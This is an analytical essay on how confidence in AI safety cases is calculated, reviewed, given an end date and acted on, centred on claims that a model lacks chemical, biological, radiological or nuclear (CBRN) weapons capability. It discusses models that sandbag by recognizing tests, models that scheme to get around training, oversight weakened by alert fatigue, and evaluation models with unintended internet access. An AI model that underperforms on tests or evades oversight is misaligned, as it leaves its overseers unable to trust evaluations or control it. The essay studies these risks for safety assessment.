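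Barrett and colleagues applied both rules to one claim in the cyber inability case, that a developer would detect a new type of attack and take its model offline within seven days. Taking a model offline is a safeguard, though it appears here in an inability argument. The claim had seven components: three pieces of evidence, a side-claim for each, and a side-claim that the steps would follow one another without delay. They gave the components invented confidences between 0.6 and 0.9, and the product was about 0.17. The doubts added up to more than 1, so the lower bound was zero.

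They then calculated how sure an assessor would have to be of each component to reach 95% overall:

product rule: 0.95^(1/7) ≈ 0.9927

sum of doubts: 1 − 0.05/7 ≈ 0.9929

Both rules require about 99.3% confidence in each of the seven components. Barrett and colleagues thought this would be extremely difficult. One component, for instance, is a forecast that executives would shut down their product within a day. The seven components are also only part of the full safety case, which would require even higher confidence in each.

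### Five premises of a CBRN claim

A claim that a model lacks CBRN capability usually depends on at least five premises.

| Premise | How it could be false |
|---|---|
| The threat model is complete | Everyone who listed routes missed the same one |
| The tests are representative | They test recall, but the real work is troubleshooting |
| Elicitation was adequate | The testers had worse tools than an attacker would |
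| The model did not deliberately underperform | It recognized the test and held back |
| The result stays valid until the next test | Somebody publishes a better prompting method |

An assessor who is 90% confident in each premise might expect to be about 90% confident in the claim. The rules give much less:

product: 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59

lower bound: 1 − 5 × 0.1 = 0.50

Under either rule, the assessor needs about 99% confidence in each premise to reach 95% overall. It is hard to see how anyone could justify 99% for the first or fourth premise today.

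Multiplying the probabilities gives the exact answer, even if the premises aren't independent, as long as each 0.9 already assumes that the earlier premises are true. Bloomfield and Rushby point this out for the cyber example, where each step depends on the one before. If the assessor judged the premises separately, the probability that all of them are true could be anywhere from 0.50 to 0.90. It is 0.50 if at most one premise can be false, and 0.90 if the premises are always all true or all false.

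The 0.59 is the probability that the whole argument works. The model might lack the capability even if the argument fails, for example because the testers missed a route that the model couldn't help with anyway. If there is a 50% chance of that kind of luck, confidence in the claim itself is

0.59 + 0.41 × 0.50 ≈ 0.80.

Barrett and colleagues assume that a claim is true only if all its premises are, which makes their results look worse than necessary. But the extra 0.21 doesn't come from the argument, so a developer shouldn't count it without separate evidence.

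Under these rules, a developer can also raise the calculated confidence by leaving out a premise. Deleting the premise about validity raises the product from 0.59 to 0.66, although it makes the case worse. Bloomfield and Rushby noticed this effect, and it is one reason to check the logic before calculating anything. Without that premise the conclusion no longer follows, so the argument should fail the check.

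Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend either rule for general use, because the results are always very low and hardly depend on the shape of the argument. They now choose a formula according to how the claims are related. When every premise is necessary, as with these five, multiplying the confidence in each premise is still appropriate. When two lines of evidence support the same claim, they multiply the doubts. If testing leaves a 5% doubt and a separate analysis leaves 10%, the remaining doubt is 0.5%, provided the two are independent.

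They then multiply by confidence in the side-claim that the two lines really are independent. If that is 90%, the result is 89.5%. This can't be right as a final answer, because testing alone gave 95%, and a second line of evidence that adds nothing should leave that figure unchanged. A better calculation would fall back on 95% if independence fails:

0.9 × 0.995 + 0.1 × 0.95 ≈ 0.99.

For CBRN claims, 90% confidence that a trial and a red team are independent may be too high, since both often work from the same list of routes.

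### A probability inside the claim

Some claims already contain a probability. A developer might be 90% confident that a graduate who seeks dangerous help has at most a 1-in-1,000 chance of getting it. The 90% is separate from that risk and describes how far to trust the argument for the claim. If a decision needs a figure for the risk, Bloomfield and Rushby recommend putting it in the claim and arguing for it there.

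A decision-maker needs both numbers. Suppose that if the claim is wrong, the graduate's chance is really 5%. The overall chance is then

0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.0059,

or about 1 in 170, nearly six times the stated limit. Most of it comes from the possibility that the claim is wrong.

### When the argument itself may be wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, showed how much this matters for very small risks. When experts calculate the probability of a catastrophe, the result holds only if their argument is sound. The full probability is

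P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe if the argument is sound) × P(sound) + P(catastrophe if it is flawed) × P(flawed).

Suppose a report puts the risk of catastrophe at one in a billion. Its argument looks very solid, so a reader puts the chance that it is flawed at only one in a thousand, and the chance of catastrophe if it is flawed at only one in a thousand too. The risk from a flawed argument is then one in a million, a thousand times the report's estimate. Making the report's calculation more precise would hardly change the total risk.

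The effect is large even for the less extreme limit in the safety case sketch by Buhl and colleagues, a one-in-ten-million chance per year of an event with 1,000 or more deaths. Suppose a developer's argument shows that its model just meets this limit. There is a 5% chance that the argument is flawed, in which case the yearly risk is one in 10,000. Then

0.95 × 10⁻⁷ + 0.05 × 10⁻⁴ ≈ 5 × 10⁻⁶,

which is about 50 times the limit. Just to keep the second term from exceeding the limit, the developer would need 99.9% confidence in the argument. If the argument has only the 0.59 from the five premises, the risk is about one in 24,000. The figure of one in 10,000 is invented, and nobody knows the real one, but the total is very sensitive to it.

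Serious arguments are flawed quite often. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract 0.1% to 1% of biomedical papers if all papers received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. They also describe the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test, which produced 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8 because the designers' model left out a reaction involving one form of lithium.

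Another of their examples is a particle collider's safety report, which argued that if the collider's collisions were dangerous, similar natural collisions in space would already have destroyed the Moon or the stars. The collider had been running for five years before two researchers noticed that observers can only exist where their own planet has survived, so Earth's survival is weaker evidence than it seems. The corrected analysis still found that the risk was tiny. But one part of the original case took about 30 steps, and even a one-in-10,000 chance of error at each step would add up to about a 0.3% chance of error overall, far more than the estimated risk.

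Ord and colleagues argue that a flaw is more likely to mean that the true risk is higher than that it is lower, because when an estimate is already close to zero, allowing for almost any error will raise it. They accept that their own argument might be wrong, but calculate that even a 10% chance that it is right would raise the one-in-a-billion estimate to about one in ten million.

Ord and colleagues' reasoning probably applies more strongly to weapons than to colliders. Physicists have no particular reason to expect a disaster even if a collider's safety report is wrong, but if a claim that a model lacks weapons capability is wrong, the model can help the people who want to build a weapon. Ord and colleagues recommend adding independent arguments, as physicists did for the Large Hadron Collider, where a later argument matters only if the earlier ones fail. A developer can do something similar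 by keeping strong safeguards on a model it believes is harmless.

### The NASA critique

*An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, 2016) examined 12 ways of calculating confidence in a safety argument. Five used Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of how probabilities depend on one another. Six treated disbelief and uncertainty separately, and one used weighted averages. Only two of the 12 came with any empirical assessment. The rest relied on an example in which the answer looked plausible.

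Graydon and Holloway changed the examples slightly and got implausible answers from nine of the techniques. Three of their tests are especially relevant to CBRN claims, and Bloomfield and Rushby replied to each.

Averaging confidence across claims can hide a weak one. If 19 claims have 95% confidence and one has 5%, the average is about 90%, even though one claim is almost certainly false. Bloomfield and Rushby reply that assessors would reject the weak claim during the logical check, before calculating an average.

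Splitting a claim can raise the average confidence. Two claims at 95% and 50% average 72.5%, but splitting the first into ten claims, each at 95%, raises the average to 90.9%. Bloomfield and Rushby consider this contrived, since less evidence for each smaller claim should mean less confidence in it. That is reasonable for a careful assessor, but a developer who wants a high number has an incentive not to lower the confidence.

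In one technique, confidence that the list of hazards was complete could fall from 99.9% to 0.01% while confidence in safety fell only from about 90% to 86%. How a technique handles an incomplete list is the most important test for a CBRN claim, because the list of routes is one of the claim's weakest parts. Bloomfield and Rushby multiply by confidence in the list, so their method would give about 90% confidence in safety when confidence in the list is 99.9%, and almost zero when it is 0.01%.

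The replies deal with these examples fairly well, but they don't answer Graydon and Holloway's broader objection that nobody has shown that such numbers help people make better decisions. Showing that would take controlled experiments or historical studies, and Bloomfield and Rushby offer neither for their new formulas. Graydon and Holloway place the burden of proof on those who propose a technique. They also quote a warning that impressive calculations could lead decision-makers to trust "superficially plausible nonsense". Practitioners seem to share these doubts. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 of them, of whom 13 viewed quantitative methods negatively and one viewed them positively.

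In 2024, Bloomfield and Rushby stressed that the purpose of their numbers was to compare arguments and that the absolute values "carry little significance". According to *CLARISSA Confidence Measures*, a set of slides about the software that supports their method, "Probabilistic doubt is not used for overall decisions". Rushby (2017) connects the need for numbers to aviation's assurance levels. If work at Level A makes a compelling case, work at lower levels must make a weaker one, and it would be useful to know how much weaker.

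In a small example from Barrett and colleagues, refuting the doubt about detecting attacks would raise confidence in the seven-day response from 0.17 to 0.25, while refuting the doubt about the shutdown would raise it only to 0.20. The individual figures don't mean much, but comparing them suggests investigating the doubt about detection first.

### Language models as an expert panel

Every calculation so far needs somebody to supply the probabilities. Human experts often disagree, and outsiders can't easily reproduce their judgments, so Barrett and colleagues tried using 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old OpenAI model, as the expert panel. The researchers gave each copy one of 40 roles, such as economist or policy analyst. The copies estimated a probability, saw a summary of the other answers and estimated again, until they roughly agreed or had completed five rounds. This imitates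 the Delphi method, an established way of combining human experts' views.

They tested the panel on 100 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus about events after the model's training data ended. It was better calibrated than the site's human forecasters, even though the humans had more recent information. Calibration means that events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. It is useful but not enough by itself. If 35 of the 100 events happened, a panel that answered "35%" to every question would be perfectly calibrated, but its answers wouldn't distinguish the more likely events from the less likely ones.

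The panel then estimated the probability that each of eight doubts about the cyber case was justified. It gave seven of them between 62% and 73%. It gave the eighth, that a model might scheme to get around further training, 19%. Over ten runs, each estimate varied by only about 4 to 7 percentage points, which Barrett and colleagues consider an advantage.

Consistent answers are easier to check, but they aren't necessarily accurate. The 50 experts share the same training data and its gaps, so their agreement is much weaker evidence of accuracy than agreement among 50 people with different experience. The panel also gave similar answers for seven rather different doubts, which suggests that it couldn't distinguish between them very well.

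These problems would be worse for CBRN claims. Forecasters can check their Metaculus answers when the events happen, but nobody finds out whether "the threat model is complete" was true unless something goes wrong. If a developer used its own model on the panel, that model would be helping to judge whether it had deliberately failed its tests. A panel of models could still be useful for suggesting defeaters or finding questions for people to examine. In the Metaculus test, the panel was wrong more often when its members disagreed, though this result just missed statistical significance.

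### Numbers, words and lists

Stating confidence as a number commits a developer to a definite claim, but it can also hide a bad judgment. Bloomfield and Rushby mention the Challenger space shuttle, whose managers relied on calculated risk estimates although engineers were seriously worried about its seals in cold weather. Words can mislead just as badly because people interpret them differently, as American decision-makers did with a "fair chance" of success before the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961. Phrases such as Anthropic's "some uncertainty" could be misread in the same way.

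A defined scale avoids part of the problem by giving each phrase a value. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest one in which "very confident" means 99%, "confident" means 90% and "neutral" means 50%. These values also show why people shouldn't combine the words by intuition. If someone is "confident" in each of the five CBRN premises, multiplying the values gives 59%, which is much closer to "neutral" than to the "confident" they would naturally report overall. Being "very confident" in all five gives 95%.

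A plain list of the remaining doubts avoids false precision and shows reviewers what to investigate, but it doesn't give an overall level of confidence. A careful developer may list 30 doubts while a careless one lists three, so an executive who compares only the lengths of the lists would trust the wrong developer.

Barrett and colleagues propose showing executives side-by-side ratings of the quality of the evidence, the quality of the argument, the level of agreement among independent experts, and the calculated confidence. In their example, the calculated confidence is low. They expect this to prompt questions, which is probably its most useful effect. They also recommend stating the chance that the claim is wrong, because "a 10% chance that the model can help" sounds more serious than "90% confident that it can't".

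For a CBRN claim, the best choice is probably a range together with a short list. The developer in the five-premise example could write:

> We think each of the five premises is 90% likely. The chance that all five are true is therefore between 50% and 90%, depending on how they are related. Our main doubts are that we may have missed a route to a weapon and that the model may have held back during testing.

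This is less reassuring than "we are confident", and a developer who wrote it would find it hard to justify weaker safeguards.

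## Reviewing the rating, letting it expire and acting when it fails

A developer that wants to release its model has a reason to rate it generously or test it less thoroughly. Companies in older industries have the same incentive, and a British safety case shows how serious the consequences can be.

### A safety case that assumed the answer

On 2 September 2006, an RAF Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in midair, and all 14 people on board died. The fire most likely started when fuel reached a very hot air duct. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had spent several years on a safety case for the Nimrod, which should have revealed this danger.

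Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, reported in 2009 that a competent safety case would have prevented the loss. The people involved had assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for about 30 years, and they treated the case as paperwork. When BAE Systems handed over its work, more than 40% of the hazards were still open. The Ministry of Defence's independent adviser, QinetiQ, approved the work without checking it properly.

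An AI developer would make the same mistake if it argued that its model lacks the capability because people have used it for a year and nobody has made a weapon with it. Few people try, and an attempt could easily take longer than a year, so the developer would probably see no weapon in that time whether or not the model could help.

Haddon-Cave suggested calling a safety case a "risk case", so that authors would look for danger instead of confirming safety. I doubt the new name alone would have prevented the loss of the Nimrod, but looking for danger might have.

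*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer version of the problem. Writing a good safety case used to show that its writers understood the system, but companies now work under more time pressure, and AI can produce documents that look coherent even if nobody understands them. The paper proposes that whoever decides on a release should state what they do and don't understand, then show that they can explain the argument, use it to make predictions and revise it when somebody challenges it. For the graduate claim, a reviewer might ask the executive which of the five premises is weakest and what the company would do if it failed. The researchers have devised such tests but have not yet tried them on anyone.

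### What six outsiders found in three months

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* probably describes the fullest test so far of an outside review of an inability claim. Its six reviewers spent about four person-months on the work. Between them they knew system safety, AI governance and machine learning, though some had never worked on a safety case. Almost all their contact with Google DeepMind was when it clarified its main claim before they started and when it had a chance to comment on a draft near the end.

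Google DeepMind argues that a misaligned model could cause severe harm only if it had both the stealth of the most skilled humans and a basic awareness of its own situation, such as whether it is in a test. It then uses test results to argue that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities. If the first claim is wrong, even perfect test results can't support the conclusion. In the CrowdStrike and Knight Capital failures, ordinary mistakes caused enormous losses without any stealth, which badly weakened the first claim and therefore the whole case.

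Before they reached the evidence, the reviewers had to define "severe harm" themselves, because Google DeepMind had not defined it in the case. Elsewhere, the company had left society to decide what counts as severe. The reviewers defined it as losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident.

The scope was also unclear, because the case covers "internal deployment", which could mean a few research teams or all of Google, with about 185,000 employees and products such as Search and Android. The difference affects how much rigour the claim needs. The reviewers analysed the stakes themselves using the car industry's three factors, and judged severity high, exposure possibly high and controllability uncertain.

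They then weighed the test results. They published no numbers, because the necessary probabilities were too subjective and the tests overlapped. Instead they used five grades, from strong confirmation down to disconfirmation:

| Claim about Gemini 2.5 Pro | Support from the tests |
|---|---|
| It doesn't reliably show top human-level stealth on Google DeepMind's own tasks | Moderate |
| It lacks that stealth in real use | Weak |
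| It doesn't reliably show the situationally aware behaviors in the tests | Moderate |
| It lacks basic situational awareness in real use | Weak |

The two people who did the weighing found it valuable because it forced them to look at the evidence from different angles, and they recommend it if time permits. But they wrote that "the outputs were not directly useful". This fits the view that confidence calculations are mostly good for finding weak points, and it is some evidence against taking a rating directly from their results.

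The reviewers tried to show that the system was unsafe by writing three "counter-cases", or arguments against relying on the original case. The first was that the tests can't establish that an ability is absent, partly because Google DeepMind had not shown that the model wasn't sandbagging. The second was that human oversight is weaker than the case assumes, since AI works faster than people can check and people grow tired of alerts. The third was that testing a product isn't enough without evidence about the process and organization that produced it. The aviation standard DO-178C similarly consists mostly of process requirements.

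Google DeepMind deserves some sympathy, because the document may have been meant only as research and the reviewers called it unusually explicit compared with most published safety justifications. Explicit arguments are easier to attack than vague ones, and I think the reviewers were right to worry that criticism like theirs might discourage developers from publishing safety cases.

### What carries over to CBRN claims

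Much of the procedure would work for the graduate claim. Reviewers could ask what harm the claim covers and which tools the model has. They could write their own list of routes before reading the developer's, which would tend to shape theirs. They could also grade narrow and broad claims separately. I expect a similar pattern, with moderate support for "graduates fail these tasks using the March version" and weak support for "graduates can't make a weapon with it".

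Counterexamples would be much harder to find than in software, where famous failures are easy to look up, because few people have tried to make biological weapons and governments keep part of what they know secret. A reviewer who did find a missing route often couldn't publish it without helping attackers, so readers would have to accept a verdict without its best supporting evidence. The reviewers of Google DeepMind's case suggest that a developer should at least say that withheld evidence exists, explain what part it plays, and show it to trusted outsiders where possible.

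A CBRN review would also need weapons specialists, who are scarcer than the generalists on this team. Three months is much longer than SecureBio had for its whole assessment of GPT-6.2 Astra, which was less than three weeks. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, 5.1 in September and 5.2 in November, so a three-month review that started on release day would finish about when the next model came out.

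### Who reviews Anthropic's claims

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has fairly detailed rules for outside review of its risk reports, but rarely requires a review. Anthropic must arrange one only if a report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automating AI research and the public version omits so much that readers can't judge the conclusions. A model that crosses CB-1 or CB-2 doesn't trigger a review.

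The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outsiders that helps choose Anthropic's board, can also ask for one. Anthropic gave it that power in April 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, and The Next Web both pointed out that the Trust had not used it for the August risk report. Mowshowitz thinks the Trust should use it next time at the latest.

The rules on who may review are good. A reviewing organization can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the people doing the work can't have close personal relationships with anyone there. An organization whose income depends entirely on Anthropic and similar companies shouldn't be chosen. The Trust must approve the choice. Reviewers see almost everything, including material that Anthropic keeps out of the public version, and may publish criticism as long as they don't reveal confidential details.

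The outside review comes late. Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer approve the risk report before it goes to the board and the Trust. Outside reviewers receive it within a week of that, and Anthropic asks for their comments within 30 days. Reviewers can therefore embarrass the company after a decision but can't delay it. Anthropic calls the arrangement an experiment and hopes eventually to have reviews finished before the board and the Trust consider a report.

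METR has completed a review under the new system, though it covered automated research rather than CBRN weapons. Anthropic's February 2026 report argued that the catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6, or a weaker Anthropic model, automating research was very low. After seeing unpublished material, METR wrote in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. METR was judging the argument, so the risk could still be very low. METR (2026) later published an updated review and expected Anthropic to revise the public report along the lines it described, so the review seems to have had some effect.

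Anthropic's chemical and biological claims have had less scrutiny of this kind. Anthropic gave outsiders a near-final version of Mythos 5.1 to examine for some other risks, such as autonomy, but disclosed no outside assessment of the model's chemical and biological risks before release. SecureBio's report on a recent Anthropic risk report appears to be the closest thing to a completed review. In the arrangement it describes, the assessor sees all the unpublished data behind a verdict, asks follow-up questions and publishes conclusions. This could work for individual models too. SecureBio would not be fully independent, since it helped create one of the tests Anthropic uses.

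Anthropic also had a copy of Mythos 5 check the draft August report for omissions, giving it access to internal messages, documents and code. According to The Next Web, this took 24 minutes and produced three criticisms, which Anthropic published. One was that a section was "more reassuring than the full record supports". This is a quick way to find omissions, but it isn't independent review, because Anthropic trained the model and the report rates that model's own risk.

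### Whether companies will do the work

None of this helps much if developers never write safety cases worth reviewing, and there is a serious argument that they won't. Very high assurance about a much more capable model might require security that can stop the best state hackers and evidence that rules out scheming. Either could take many years. A company that stopped work until it had both would fall behind its competitors. If it also believed it was more careful than they were, it might decide that stopping would make the world less safe.

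Anthropic accepts much of this reasoning. Its earlier policy committed it to reducing the risk from its models to an acceptable level regardless of what other companies did. Its 2026 policy separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and does not unconditionally commit it to doing the latter alone. Anthropic argues that if it made that commitment, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace".

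Outside review only partly corrects for bad incentives. It can counter confirmation bias and conflicts of interest, as the reviewers of Google DeepMind's case argue, and METR's review is a decent example. A reviewer can make a bad argument harder to defend, but the company still loses just as much by waiting. Aviation regulators change a manufacturer's incentives because they can refuse to approve an airplane, and no AI reviewer has that power over Anthropic or Google DeepMind.

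The objection applies less to CBRN claims about models that the developer runs on its own computers. If the case for inability is weak, the developer can assume that the model is dangerous and protect it accordingly, which is far less burdensome than pausing. The objection applies fully to a developer that wants to publish the weights, because a failed case would mean not publishing.

### When a rating should lapse

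An approval without an end date makes sense for a product that mostly stays the same after it is checked. An airliner's type certificate, the regulator's approval of its design, normally remains in force unless the holder surrenders it or the regulator suspends or withdraws it, and the manufacturer needs approval to change the design. After the second 737 MAX crash, the FAA grounded the airplane from March 2019 to November 2020, by which time Boeing had changed MCAS, a flight-control system, to compare readings from two sensors.

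AI developers deliberately make their models more capable. The reviewers of Google DeepMind's case considered this a fundamental problem. Situational awareness makes a model more useful, so the company is working to add an ability that its argument assumes the model lacks. Similarly, a developer that wants to help drug researchers will keep improving the biological knowledge that its model must lack for the graduate claim to hold.

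Google DeepMind partly allows for this with its early warning levels. If a model stays below one, the company assumes that models it develops before the next regular test will stay below the full threshold. The reviewers wanted the case to say, in addition, what observed behavior would make it invalid. For the graduate claim, the list of triggers might look like this:

| Trigger | How it could make the claim false | Response |
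|---|---|---|
| New tools | Laboratory software supplies a step that the model couldn't do | Repeat the affected tests before turning the tool on |
| Further training | Training for another purpose adds or restores dangerous knowledge | Test the new weights as a new version |
| Better elicitation | The same weights do more with a new method | Rerun the old tests with that method |
| Published or stolen weights | Attackers can spend more than $100,000 on training | Withdraw the claim, since its limits no longer hold |
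| Incidents | Misuse, or a fault in a test, shows that a premise was wrong | Suspend the claim until somebody has checked every premise |

The developer controls the first two and can test beforehand. It may not hear about a new elicitation method or a theft until much later, so someone has to be responsible for watching for them.

In *Defeater Cards*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) propose keeping a short record of each doubt, with the version it applies to, who raised it, what risk remains and what event should reopen it. For the doubt that the model held back in testing, the card might list a new sign of sandbagging in a related model as a reason to reopen it. They based the format on 46 papers and tried it in two case studies, so nobody yet knows whether it catches problems in practice. Still, it would take little effort to try, and it would preserve old doubts that might otherwise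 be forgotten when people leave a company.

Incidents can also show that a rating was wrong from the start. When Anthropic discovered that its biological weapons classifiers had not been running on contractors' conversations, it changed its February risk rating from very low to low. The Next Web reports that about 50,000 people had access without the classifiers, and that the February report had not considered the contractors' platforms. The setting that turned off the classifiers also turned off the logs, which made the gap harder to notice.

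Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 5 to recheck the raw conversations, and the model flagged 1,197 as high risk. All but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate red-teaming. Staff read those 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic still concluded that other undiscovered problems of this kind had become more likely. I think that was right, because the fault went unnoticed for eleven months, which is evidence about how well the company looks for faults.

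An incident at another company can also matter. Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment risk partly because of disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests. Mowshowitz adds that Anthropic found one of its own failures only after events at OpenAI prompted a large review. In that failure, models in an evaluation had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times.

### Choosing an end date

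Since nobody will notice every trigger, the claim also needs an end date. Part of the calculation concerns gradual improvement. Suppose that graduates complete 16% of the tasks, that the danger level begins at 20%, and that better elicitation raises scores by half each year. The score would reach the danger level after

ln(20/16) / ln(1.5) ≈ 0.55 years,

or about six and a half months. Starting from 13% it would take about a year, and starting from 18% only about three months. The claim should end some time before that, because the growth rate is a guess.

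The other part concerns sudden changes, such as somebody publishing a method that makes the claim false. If the chance of this is 5% each month, the chance that the claim is still true after n months is 0.95ⁿ, which is about 90% after two months and 74% after six. The five-premise calculation used 90% for the premise that the result stays valid. On these numbers, the developer could justify that figure for two months, but the graduate claim runs for six.

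Testing more often can reduce the quality of each round. Anthropic's first policy called for new evaluations every three months. After finishing one round three days late, Anthropic extended the interval to six months in October 2024 to avoid "lower-quality, rushed elicitation". It now publishes a risk report every three to six months, and a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analyzed.

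Rushed tests every three months could well be worse than good tests every six, because a model's failure on a test is weak evidence that it lacks a capability if the testers did a poor job of eliciting it. A developer could also run automated tests monthly with the newest methods and repeat the expensive trials less often. A jump in the automated test scores would then end the claim early.

### What to do when the rating falls short

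If the developer needs 95% confidence in the graduate claim but can justify only 59%, or if the claim has lapsed, the developer has four choices.

The developer can narrow the claim, for example from biology graduates to people with no scientific training, which may well make it easier to support. But narrowing the claim doesn't reduce the risk from graduates who can still use the model, so the developer now needs safeguards against them or has to deny them access.

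It can gather more evidence, which makes sense if one doubt accounts for most of the shortfall and a test could settle it. If the doubt is about uplift in the laboratory, ruling out an increase of 5 percentage points could require a trial with about 600 people, and the model might be out of date before the trial ended.

It can shorten the validity period, but this helps only a little. Cutting the graduate claim's period to one month would raise confidence in the last of the five premises from 90% to 95%. The product of all five would rise only from 0.59 to about 0.62, because a shorter period doesn't reduce the doubts about the other four.

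The developer can instead assume that the model has the capability and rely on safeguards, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4 in what it called a "precautionary decision". For a model that the developer hosts, this will usually be the best choice, at least until the evidence improves. The developer then needs a separate safety case for the safeguards, with its own tests and end date. The contractor gap is a good reason not to assume that this second case holds.

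The developer should decide which of these applies before it sees the results. Mowshowitz expects a company whose model technically crosses a threshold, but seems harmless, to change the threshold or find another way around it. He would rather see companies honor their thresholds even then, because that is the purpose of a commitment. He also expects companies to be cautious with a model that is technically below the threshold but obviously risky, and he thinks Anthropic's and OpenAI's recent release decisions have been good. A simple default would be to treat a failed or lapsed claim as false until somebody renews it, so the developer would have to keep stronger safeguards for longer if testing was slow.

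Publishing the weights closes most of these choices:

| Choice | While the developer hosts the model | After it publishes the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow the claim | Works if safeguards cover the people or tasks left out | Changes the wording, but everybody still has the model |
| Gather more evidence | Can change who gets access | Can only warn others |
| Shorten the validity period | Brings the next test forward | Can't recall the copies |
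| Assume the capability and rely on safeguards | Usually the best choice | Closed, because users can remove the safeguards |

Evidence gathered after a model's weights are published still has some value, since a warning might help suppliers of genetic material or public health agencies prepare. A developer that intends to publish the weights could first host the model with safeguards on and give outside specialists six months with a version that has none. If the specialists find better ways to draw out the model's abilities during that time, the developer can still withhold the weights.
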